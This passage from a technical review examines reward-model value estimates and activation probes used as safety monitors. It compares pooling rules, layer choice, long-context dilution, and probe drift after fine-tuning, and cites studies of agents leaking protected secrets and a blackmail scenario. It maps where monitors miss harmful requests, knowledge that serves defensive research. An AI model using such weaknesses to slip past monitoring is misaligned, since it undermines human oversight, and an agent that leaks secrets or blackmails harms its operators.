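The first half of a response often contains enough information to predict whether people will prefer it. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested whether reward models' scores reflect this information by comparing the scores of paired responses at their midpoints. In seven models trained with the standard loss, the preferred response had the higher midpoint score in 48.0% to 60.1% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

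Nikulkov then trained the same models on the same data with two extra loss terms for each response:

L_LA = Σ_{k<K} (r_k − sg[r_K])²

L_sm = Σ_{k<K} (r_k − sg[r_{k+1}])²

L = L_BT + 0.01 L_LA + 0.1 L_sm

The lookahead term, L_LA, pulls every score towards the final one, and the smoothness term, L_sm, pulls every score towards the next one. The stop-gradient, sg, blocks gradients through the later score, so the earlier score moves towards the later one and not the reverse.

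The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average. If half of the responses with a certain opening score 6 and the other half score 2, the best prediction for that opening is 4. In the ideal case, r_k is therefore the expected final reward given the text so far. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a prediction a value function, and the two terms match the two standard ways of training one.

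The table also includes ImplicitPRM, an earlier method that scores each token by how much more likely it is under the trained model than under the original model.

| Model | Final accuracy, standard loss | Final accuracy, added terms | Midpoint accuracy, standard loss | Midpoint accuracy, added terms | Midpoint accuracy, ImplicitPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 63.5% | 73.6% |
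| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 89.7% | 50.4% | 78.1% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.7% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% | 78.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 84.7% | 79.8% |

The added terms raised midpoint accuracy in every model, though only slightly in Qwen3 1.7B, and barely changed final accuracy. The terms need small weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, the lookahead term alone raised midpoint accuracy to 77.9% at a weight of 0.01 without hurting final accuracy, but at a weight of 1 it cut final accuracy to 72.8%. At that higher weight, the published final accuracy was better without the stop-gradient, at 83.8%, although Nikulkov writes that the stop-gradient protects final accuracy.

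When a response listed the Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of an 8, the new score dropped sharply at the wrong number. A version trained on maths solutions, with labels only for the final answer, scored 44.9 on a test of finding faulty steps, compared with 43.2 for ImplicitPRM and 78.3 for a larger model trained with a label for every step. Reinforcement learning for chat models often needs a value model separate from the reward model. Using one frozen reward model as both cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%.

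The scores are only approximate expectations. The higher a score was partway through a response, the more it tended to rise afterwards, whereas exact expectations would not show this trend.

The standard and modified models have the same head and take the reward from the same token. They differ only in where the loss applies, and this difference turned near-random midpoint scores into useful predictions. Knowing which position the head reads is therefore not enough to predict how informative the scores at other positions will be.

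The standard models' midpoint activations may still contain information about quality, despite the near-random scores. Training fitted w only to activations at the end of a response, so at the midpoint the information could lie in directions that don't affect the score. Irrelevant variation along w could also hide it. In the standard Llama model, the score typically changed by about three points from one token to the next, so the token at the midpoint may affect the score more than the quality of the response does.

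ImplicitPRM's results show that the first halves of the responses contain enough information to rank about three quarters of the pairs correctly. But ImplicitPRM trains the model differently, so this doesn't show that the standard models' activations hold that information. To find out, a researcher could freeze a standard reward model and fit a new linear head to its midpoint activations. If the new head ranked the pairs well, the added terms may mainly have made existing information readable by w. If it ranked them poorly, the added terms probably changed what the model stores, or at least how it stores it.

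### Interpretability with a single output direction

Many interpretability tools for language models rely on the unembedding, which has a separate output vector for each token in the vocabulary. A reward head has only w. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the reward splits into a sum:

r = w · h_embed + Σ_ℓ (w · attn_ℓ + w · mlp_ℓ) + b

Here h_embed is the embedding of the final token, and attn_ℓ and mlp_ℓ are what layer ℓ's attention and MLP add at that position. The split is exact if the final normalisation stays fixed.

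*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library built around this equation. The library can also apply w to the residual stream after each layer, to find where the preferred response begins to score higher than the rejected one. In Skywork, a 32-layer reward model, the gap between the two scores reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, it reached that point at 64% to 78%, depending on the type of response pair. ArmoRM combines 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt, but the library uses the plain average of their directions by default. Part of the difference between the models may therefore come from measuring along a direction that ArmoRM does not use. As with the unembedding, this method detects only information already in the form that the head reads.

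Nadaf then compared each component's share of the reward with the effect of patching it between the preferred and the rejected response, and found that the two measures disagreed. In one pair scored by Skywork, the last MLP had the largest share, 5.6 points, but patching it had almost no effect, while patching the first MLP changed the reward by 30.3 points. Across all 64 components, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM, based on three pairs for each model. Nadaf attributes the disagreement to other paths compensating when a late MLP changes.

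That explanation cannot apply to the last MLP, since only the normalisation and the head come after it. Swapping its output at the final token must change the reward by roughly the difference between its shares in the two responses. The effect could be close to zero if the last MLP contributes about 5.6 points to both good and bad responses. Its large share would then account for little of the preference.

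The large effects in early layers are also doubtful. A change of 30.3 points is almost five times the average gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected responses of that type. Swapping the first MLP's output across a whole text gives later layers information about the wrong words, which may disrupt the model more than it transfers a preference. A fairer test of late components would compare the patching effect with the difference in shares between the two responses. A fairer test of early components would use pairs that differ in only a few words, so that the patched activations stay close to normal.

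## Where to place a probe and how to pool its scores

A safety probe is a second output head that a developer adds to a frozen model, for example to score how dangerous a request is. The probe can't change the model's activations, but the developer chooses which layer and positions it reads and how it combines them. None of these choices has to match the model's own head.

Probes are attractive as monitors because they use activations the model computes anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimated that its probes needed about one-millionth of the computation of separate language models that performed about as well.

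### Choosing a layer

McKenzie and colleagues tested probes at each of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers, using held-out parts of their training data. Accuracy rose until layer 30 and then slowly declined, and they used layer 31.

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Their probes predict from the prompt and the reasoning whether the answer will be harmful. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. In a 32-layer model, a pooled probe reached 64% at the first layer, 95% at layer 13 and 91% at the last.

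In both cases the probe worked best at a layer well below the one that feeds the model's own head. This fits the evidence that later layers are increasingly devoted to next-token prediction, although the probe's performance declined only slightly towards the top layers.

A probe can also read several layers. Chrabąszcz and colleagues fit a separate probe to every second layer, starting partway up the model, and learn how to weight the layers' scores. This did at least as well as using the best single layer and removed the need to search for that layer. The probes are large, with 46 to 86 million parameters, whereas a linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B has about 8,000.

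Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, use every token at every layer as the probe's input. Their probe summarises the tokens within each layer, then combines the layers' summaries. They tried plain pooling, a small scoring network with 100,000 parameters, and self-attention with up to 35 million. On safety and sentiment benchmarks, these probes outperformed a method that reuses only the model's output logits and were competitive with much larger specialised classifiers.

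### Six pooling rules

A text has many tokens, but a monitor usually needs one score for the whole text. Suppose the probe gives token i the score s_i = w · h_i, where h_i is the activation at the chosen layer and w is a learned vector. The table lists six ways to combine the scores of n tokens. The last column shows the result of each for a text of 1,000 tokens in which ten tokens score 6 and the rest score 0.

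| Rule | Formula | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | s_n | 6 if the last token is one of the ten, otherwise 0 |
| Mean | (1/n) Σ_i s_i | 0.06 |
| Maximum | max_i s_i | 6 |
| Softmax-weighted | Σ_i a_i s_i, with a_i = exp(s_i/φ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/φ) | 0.19 for φ = 5, 4.8 for φ = 1 |
| Rolling window | highest mean of any T neighbouring scores | For T = 10: 6 if the ten are adjacent, 0.6 if they are far apart |
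| Attention | Σ_i a_i (v · h_i), with a_i = exp(q · h_i) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j) | Between 0 and 6, depending on q |

The softmax-weighted score is close to the mean when the temperature φ is very high and close to the maximum when φ is near zero. Attention pooling uses one vector, q, to determine how much each token counts and another, v, to determine the value it contributes, whereas softmax weighting uses the same vector for both.

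The last-token rule works only if the model has brought the relevant information to that position. The causal mask allows this but doesn't guarantee it. In chat models, for example, harmfulness and refusal were most prominent at different positions near the end of the prompt.

### Ten tokens in a thousand

The maximum looks far better than the mean in this example only because the other 990 tokens score exactly 0, whereas real scores vary. Suppose every token's score also includes independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score then averages about 3.2 in a harmless text of 1,000 tokens, compared with 7.5 in the harmful text. The mean separates the texts less well but is still useful, because the means of harmless texts have a standard deviation of only 0.03, which puts the harmful text's mean of 0.06 1.9 standard deviations above the harmless average.

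Both results change with text length. In the next table, each rule uses the threshold at which it flags 1% of harmless 1,000-token texts, even when the texts are longer. Whatever its length, each harmful text contains ten tokens that score 6 before noise is added.

| Tokens | Mean: harmful texts missed | Mean: harmless texts flagged | Maximum: harmful texts missed | Maximum: harmless texts flagged |
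|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67% | 1% | Almost none | 1% |
| 10,000 | Almost all | Almost none | Almost none | 10% |
| 100,000 | Almost all | Almost none | Almost none | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost all | Almost none | Almost none | Almost all |

Averaging token scores fails on long texts because neutral tokens dilute the signal. Taking the maximum also fails, because every extra token is another chance for a high score, but this is easier to fix. At a million tokens, raising the maximum's threshold from 4.3 to 5.6 brings false alarms back to 1%, and the probe still catches nearly every harmful text. Changing the threshold doesn't fix the mean, because at that length the mean scores of harmful and harmless texts are only 0.06 standard deviations apart.

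However, the fix depends on the noise being normally distributed. If harmless words occasionally score 8, a long text will probably contain one that does, and raising the threshold won't separate that text from an attack.

The ranking reverses when the signal is spread out. Suppose a harmful text raises all 1,000 scores by 0.2 instead. The mean is 6.3 standard deviations above its harmless average, so it catches practically every such text at a 1% false-alarm rate. The maximum rises only from 3.2 to 3.4 on average, so it catches only 2.4% of these texts at the same false-alarm rate.

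At this length, softmax weighting with φ = 5 scores the harmful text about six standard deviations above the harmless average, whether its signal is in ten tokens or in all of them. But every neutral token keeps some weight, so at a million tokens the gap for the ten-token signal shrinks to 0.2 standard deviations.

Attention pooling has the same weakness. For ten tokens to receive half of the total weight, their values of q · h must exceed those of the other tokens by about 4.6 in a text of 1,000 tokens and 11.5 in a text of a million. Training a probe on short texts does not require it to learn the larger gap.

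### Conversations of ordinary length

McKenzie and colleagues compared all six rules on "high-stakes" conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, which included medical transcripts, tool use and attempts to elicit harmful answers. No text in the test datasets was longer than 4,000 tokens.

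Attention, softmax weighting (φ = 5) and the mean were the best ways to pool a probe's scores, and they performed similarly. Attention was slightly ahead on the development data and softmax weighting on the test data, where the best probes had an average AUROC above 91%. The mean did best when there were few training examples. Using only the last token gave consistently poor results. The maximum and the rolling window (T = 40) were generally weaker than the top three, but nearly matched the best rules on one set of medical dialogues.

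McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation usually depend on its whole context, which a rule that picks out a few tokens can't capture. On this view, the medical dialogues are an exception because specific words indicate the stakes.

The experiment may have favoured the broader rules in two ways. First, McKenzie and colleagues removed training examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily, so that the probes wouldn't rely on words like "trivial", but this also removed the examples with the most concentrated signals. Second, they used an early probe design to choose a single layer for all the rules, although the best layer for the maximum may differ from the best layer for the mean.

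Their attention probe still made mistakes that a designer would expect from pooling. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not when they removed the word "emergency". It also gave a request for instructions on harassing people a lower score when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. In another text, the word "jammer" had a high danger score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes.

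The research group EleutherAI got less uniform results from two small Gemma models. The mean was generally better than the last token on one collection of classification tasks and worse on another. Attention pooling with a single query had mixed results against the mean on the first collection. With eight queries, each with its own weights and values, it mostly did better than the mean.

EleutherAI's attention probes also add a learned position bias, which can put all the weight on the last token if it is large enough. They can therefore do anything a last-token probe can. But they were not clearly better than last-token probes on the second collection, so training doesn't always find the best pooling that a flexible rule allows.

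### Inputs of up to a million tokens

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested much longer inputs. Their probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and set the thresholds without any long ones. The test prompts combined a single request with code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

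They proposed a rule called MultiMax for such inputs. A small network first transforms each activation h_i into y_i. MultiMax then takes the highest score for each of H learned vectors and adds the results:

f = Σ_k max_i (v_k · y_i)

Another of their designs computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. They also tested an earlier method that trains a linear probe on the mean but then takes the highest value of a moving average, m_i = ½ s_i + ½ m_{i−1}.

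| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Trained with attention, read with MultiMax | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
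| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| MultiMax with 20 vectors | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Attention in rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt, no probe | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The weighted error covers all their test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

As in the worked example, taking the mean tends to miss attacks, while taking the maximum tends to flag harmless inputs. The linear probe with the mean missed nearly every long attack, though it caught most short ones. MultiMax missed almost none but flagged far more harmless inputs. A low miss rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a probe works. The version with 20 vectors caught every long attack, but it would have caught most of them just by reacting to the code.

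Using more vectors probably makes the problem worse because MultiMax sums 20 maxima, each of which rises with length. Some MultiMax probes varied widely between training runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The pooling rule used in training also affects how often a probe flags harmless text. A probe trained with attention pooling but read with MultiMax flagged 44% of harmless long inputs, compared with 7.8% for one trained and read with MultiMax. Attention pooling can give little weight to an isolated high score in a harmless text, so training may not remove it. If training uses the maximum, the same score directly increases the loss.

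In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the standard attention probe flagged no harmless long inputs but missed 88% of the attacks. This contradicts their claim that softmax weighting makes attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs, and it is what dilution would produce. Training on long inputs cut the misses to 1.3%, so attention pooling can find a short request among a million tokens once the probe has learned suitable weights. However, training on long inputs was 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory.

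The window-based probe came close to this result after training only on short prompts. A window limits how many neutral tokens can dilute a signal, and averaging within it reduces the effect of a single high score. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for further tests, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

The same trade-off appeared in multi-turn conversations, where attackers reveal their aim gradually. The linear probe missed 63% of these attacks when its scores were averaged. Using the highest moving average instead cut the miss rate to 5% but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

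How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. They and Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend using a probe as a first filter and sending uncertain cases to a language model. Kramár and colleagues sent 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower error than with either monitor alone, though the error margins were wide. Pooling rules close to the maximum are more practical for a first filter, which can tolerate some extra false alarms, than for a monitor that blocks users directly.

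### Reasoning traces

In May 2026, Chrabąszcz and colleagues reported a much larger difference between pooling rules in the first version of their paper on reasoning models. The mean and the last token performed close to chance, while the maximum usually exceeded 90% and reached 95% according to the abstract. They suggested that the mean dilutes a harmful signal among the many neutral tokens in a chain of reasoning.

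The result for the mean came from a rounding error. The mean and last-token probes compare two numbers in the thousands that differ by only about 1. The original evaluation used a number format whose neighbouring values are 8 to 16 apart at that size, which erased the difference. With a more precise format, the mean probe averaged an AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 92.5% for the maximum and 72.0% for the last token. The maximum beat the mean in only 18 of 28 comparisons.

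The remaining gap of about one point can't be attributed to pooling alone, because the probes differ in other ways. The maximum probe passes each token through a three-layer network, takes the highest value of each feature across tokens, and applies a linear classifier to those values. It can therefore combine features from different tokens, unlike a probe that selects the token with the highest score. The other two probes use a simpler statistical classifier.

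The last token's weakness also depends on the training text. The table averages the published results over the seven models, all tested on the models' own prompts and reasoning.

| Training text | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled conversations inside a template | 70.5% | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Labelled responses alone inside a template | 53.3% | 84.4% | 87.8% |
| Labelled conversations without a template | 78.7% | 92.4% | 94.0% |
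| The model's own prompts and reasoning | 85.5% | 95.4% | 96.0% |

Both templates end with the words "The above content is", so a last-token probe learns from the activation at "is". The test applies it to the end of a chain of reasoning, where the model is doing something else. This mismatch could explain much of the gap. When the training and test texts were the same kind, the last token was still ten points behind the mean, but no longer close to chance.

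Pooling also affects how a score changes as the model writes. Chrabąszcz and colleagues computed the score after every token and called the resulting curve a probe trajectory. The last-token score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, too much for any single reading to be reliable. A running mean is steadier, but it responds slowly if the model turns towards a harmful answer after 1,000 tokens, because token t moves the mean by only 1/t of the difference between the new score and the current mean.

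The maximum probe keeps the highest value of each feature so far. Its score can still fall, because some features count against harmfulness.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained a second classifier on properties of the trajectory, such as its final value, slope and variability. This pooling rule takes the order of the scores into account. They tested it on 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. The second classifier added 21.7 points on average where the maximum probe's AUROC was below 70%, but its average gain was zero where the maximum probe's AUROC was at least 80%.

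The cases that matter most for monitoring are those in which the written reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the second classifier caught 42.1% of these and the maximum probe caught 38.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How far the spread of the signal explains the results

After the correction, these studies disagree much less than they first appeared to. The mean worked well on conversations of up to 4,000 tokens and on chains of reasoning with a median length of about 600 tokens, but it failed when one request was surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. This matches the worked example if the signal is fairly broad in the first two cases and very concentrated in the third.

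None of the studies tested this explanation directly, because none measured what share of the tokens carried the signal. A harmful request may take up ten tokens, but attention can copy information about it to many later ones, so the share depends on the model and the layer as well as the text. The studies also used different models, labels and training texts. McKenzie and colleagues compared pooling rules mainly by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, while Kramár and colleagues applied fixed thresholds to inputs far longer than those used to set them.

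The comparison of short and long attacks on Gemini comes closest for text, since both tests used the same probes. But the underlying requests differed, and long inputs may change the activations in ways unrelated to dilution.

*Foveated Probes* provides a cleaner comparison for concentrated signals, using a vision model. Learned attention pooling and average pooling read the same frozen patch tokens, but only attention pooling recovered the details of a small target.

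A similar test for text would insert one or more copies of the same harmful passage into harmless documents of different lengths. The researcher would score every document with the same per-token probe under each pooling rule, and set a separate threshold for each length. In the worked example, the mean separates the two kinds of text in proportion to k/√n, where k is the number of tokens that carry the signal and n is the length. If the length doubles, the mean should therefore need about 1.4 times as many copies to do equally well, while the maximum should need almost no extra copies. If the mean did equally well at every length with a single copy, the model would probably be spreading the signal across later tokens.

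## Whether a monitor must read the sites that drive the decision

In the studies of probe placement so far, researchers mostly chose layers and pooling rules by testing which ones scored best on labelled examples. The output head suggests a way to choose in advance, by the following argument:

1. A monitor should track what the model will do.
2. Causally used information determines what the model will do.
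3. The head's design influences where that information sits.
4. Developers should therefore place monitors by reference to the head.

### Testing the premises

Some monitors don't need to predict the model's behaviour. A company looking for users who want help with cyberattacks should flag a request even if the model is going to refuse it. A model's ability to recognise harm can also be separate from its ability to produce it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing certain weights impaired a model's ability to write harmful responses but preserved much of its knowledge about harm. A probe for harmful requests might work equally well before and after that change, even though the model would behave differently.

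The information a model causally uses determines its next output, apart from random sampling, but an agent's later actions also depend on messages it hasn't received yet. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured how quickly predictions get worse the further ahead they are made. In simulated workplaces, one AI agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret that its operator had told it to protect. Before each call to the model, a linear probe read the last token of the prompt. In Qwen3-32B, the probe's AUROC was 96% for whether this call would leak the secret, 75% for the next call, and 53% for whether the agent would ever leak it, which is barely better than guessing.

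The head alone determines the location of decision-relevant information only after the last layer. At that point, the position the head reads in a language model holds everything that determines the next token. A monitor gains little by reading this position, because the vocabulary is much larger than the length of the activation vector, and the normalised activation can usually be worked out from the full set of logits. In lower layers, where probes tend to work best, the location of the information also depends on training.

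Given these premises, we can tell from the head where information must arrive in time for the next output, but not which earlier site is best for detecting it.

### Whether an unused copy is enough

The strongest objection to the argument is that a detector needs only a reliable correlate of the behaviour. In the colour-matching toy model from the opening section, a monitor that reads the unused copy of the answer in the patch tokens would always be right, while one that reads the first patch's colour, which the model uses, would do no better than chance. Huang and Chang found both kinds of site in their counting model. Causal use is neither necessary nor sufficient for a site to be useful to a monitor.

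Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this objection in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They gave language models moral questions with a hint that favoured one answer, and trained monitors to predict whether the hint had changed the model's answer. Each monitor was a small set of extra weights that was activated after the answer and had access to the model's stored state for the whole conversation.

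Oldfield and colleagues compared a monitor that read activations from the original run with monitors that read activations from reruns of the same model on altered input. For the reruns, they put the same text into a single user message, added a system prompt, or paraphrased the question. The rerun monitors still had to predict what had happened in the original run, although none of the activations they read had caused the original answer.

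Across four models, the monitors' AUROC was 96% to 98% with the original run, 95% to 97% with the single message or the system prompt, and 87% to 91% with the paraphrase. AUROC was at most 1.4 percentage points higher with the original run than with the best alternative.

This supports the objection, although a rerun on identical text probably repeats much of the same computation, so it is an unusually good correlate. The monitors also had access to all positions, so the experiment doesn't compare sites. The original run often helped more on questions where paraphrasing changed whether the hint made a difference. Similar text led to different behaviour there, so a correlate is more likely to fail.

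### New inputs

The best reply to the objection is that an unused copy can fail to match the model's behaviour. In the toy model, further training could stop layer 3 from copying the answer into the patch tokens without changing any output, and the loss would not prevent this. An unfamiliar input could also disrupt the copy while leaving the answer intact.

Sharma and colleagues' bracket-sequence transformers provide a small test of the reply. Probes could recover nesting depth, the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing a few distance directions from the residual stream did as little damage as removing the depth directions, but the model depended heavily on the attention link between matching brackets. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the model causally used only the identity of the open bracket.

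They then tested the probes on longer or more deeply nested sequences than the probes were trained on. The model itself stayed at least 99.4% accurate on distant pairs.

| Quantity and measure | Similar sequences | Longer sequences | Deeper nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, correlation with the true value | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Distance, correlation with the true value | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
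| Open bracket to close next, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The probes for depth and distance, the two apparently unused quantities, got much worse, as expected if the reply is right. But the new sequences contained larger depths and distances than the probes were trained on, while the bracket types stayed the same. The perfect probe also read the open bracket's identity from the residual stream, where removing the relevant direction did much less damage than blocking the attention link. So a copy that the model depended on only slightly remained completely reliable. Depth and distance weren't entirely unused either, since their directions helped guide attention.

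Probes on larger models often fail on new inputs too. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but on negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions did not consistently rank actual lies above honest answers. In *Position* (2026), deception probes often flagged harmless sarcasm and recitation.

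As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the intended property in its training examples. This can happen as easily at a site the model uses as at one it doesn't, so these failures don't show that the probes read unused information.

### Further training

After fine-tuning, a copy of the decision-relevant information might also no longer match the model's behaviour. A monitor of harmful requests needs information about harm to survive when the model's refusals change. Zhao and colleagues found that this information largely survived fine-tuning that made models accept harmful instructions. They used it to build a detector, Latent Guard, which was 75% accurate on harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

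In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed the refusal direction from the language model OLMo-3. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while a probe for moral content stayed 100% accurate. The probe's accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because only a tenth of the refusal direction's length lay within the subspace for moral content, so removing that direction could hardly have damaged the probe.

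In contrast, *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning rotated the directions that represent harmfulness by an average of 54.4°, but a frozen probe might still work. If the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations stays the same, a probe along the old direction measures cos 54.4°, or 58%, of that distance. With normally distributed scores, a gap of four standard deviations would shrink to 2.3, and the probe's AUROC would fall from 99.8% to 95%.

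Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured such losses using frozen probes on two language models. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least five points in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, it fell that much in at most 3.3% of cases. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that refusal fine-tuning degraded probes more than quantization alone did, with losses of roughly 8 to 10 points in one model.

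In Duan's tests, new probes trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the loss, so most of the information had moved rather than disappeared. Duan also tested an easier repair, which was to run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fit a map from the new activations to the old ones. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

Duan's main probes read the last token of the prompt, where the head also reads, but this did not protect them from drift. Causally used information can also move, because fine-tuning can change the layers that write it and the layers that use it together. Supporting the reply to the objection would require evidence that used information drifts less than unused copies, and these studies don't compare the two.

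### Detecting the situation instead of the action

Probes can also fail by detecting the circumstances of an action instead of the action. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026) reports three unsuccessful attempts to predict harmful behaviour from internal activations.

One direction in a Qwen coding model perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the original, but readings along it never crossed the alarm threshold in 342 cases where Qwen continued an unsafe reply.

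In Llama-3.1-8B, probes at the last token of partly written unsafe replies identified the domain of the prompt with an AUROC of 99.9%. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached 80.1%, and was only 5.1 points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of the six combinations of domains, training on one gave no benefit in the other. These probes read the position from which the model continued its reply, so reading the right position was not enough to predict the model's behaviour well.

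The third attempt used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. The readings made sense as emotions, but were indistinguishable in two versions of the scenario until the text first differed. The causal mask guarantees this, since identical text produces identical activations up to that point. Adding these directions to the model's activations was more informative. The effects looked less specific to emotion when Fomin and colleagues compared them with the effects of unrelated directions, such as ones for cats and weather.

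Raghav's probe can predict some actions just before they happen. On new test episodes, it caught 31 of 38 leaks and flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent never gave in. But a text classifier that used only word frequencies did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 96% against the probe's 98%. The probe also responded mainly to disclosure, whether or not the disclosure broke a rule. When Raghav replayed the leaking calls under a rule that permitted sharing, the median change in the probe's score was zero.

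Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, trained a probe to make this distinction. They gave agents pairs of tasks that differed in one fact, which determined whether an action was authorised. The training examples of acceptable behaviour included the same action when it was authorised. Just before the agent wrote its tool call, the probe predicted violations with an AUROC of 94%. It flagged 84% to 98% of violations and 7% to 14% of the authorised actions. Monitors that read only text did about as well.

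Both probes read the last token before the model's next output, so they probably detected different things because they were trained on different examples, though the tasks and models also differed.

### Detection, prediction and steering

A monitor for harmful inputs can read any signal that reliably correlates with harmfulness, even if the model doesn't use that signal to make its decision. A monitor that predicts the model's actions needs a signal that correlates with those actions on the inputs where the monitor will be used. Reading a site that drives the decision may make that correlation more likely to hold, but the evidence doesn't establish that it does.

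Editing a model's activations can steer its output only if later computation depends on the edited activations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared the best layers for detection and steering in a 32-layer Llama model.

| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Best five layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
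| High-stakes requests | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) | 19 | 6–10 |

The steering layers were chosen by how far an edit changed the model's yes-or-no judgement about a transcript. This test favours early layers because the edits were made only to the transcript's tokens, while the model answered at a later position. An edit could affect the answer only if enough layers remained for attention to carry its effect there. Edits that changed the model's judgement often left its behaviour unchanged. When the model wrote its own responses to unfamiliar prompts, steering towards deception or high stakes had little effect on how strongly the responses showed the target behaviour, as rated by another language model.

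A developer can also control a model without editing its activations. The method in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) generates several candidates for the next sentence, scores each with a probe, and keeps the best one. The probe only has to predict the behaviour, so reading a reliable copy of the decision-relevant information could be enough, even if the model doesn't use that copy.

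### A placement procedure

The procedure below combines experimental findings with inferences from them. The evidence supports individual steps but doesn't show that the whole procedure produces better monitors.

1. **List the positions that the head reads and those where training applied a loss.** The architecture determines which positions can affect the output after the last layer. Experiments support including the loss positions, since adding a loss at every token made reward models' scores partway through a response much more informative. Using this list to choose where to search first is an inference.

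2. **Plot decodability and causal effect at each site.** Evidence supports measuring both. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, a probe along one direction in Chameleon-7B was informative from layer 0 to layer 15, and did not single out layer 5, where interventions had the largest effect. The test inputs should include cases where the same situation leads to different actions, and the plot should include a trained text classifier for comparison. If two sites detect the behaviour equally well, choosing the one with the larger causal effect is a reasonable inference, but not an established rule.

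3. **Use realistic replacements to measure causal effects.** This step rests on evidence, because replacing register tokens with zeros greatly exaggerated how much models needed their contents. It also helps to check that the output remains valid. Tiwari and colleagues interpreted changed answers only when the model still answered "True" or "False".

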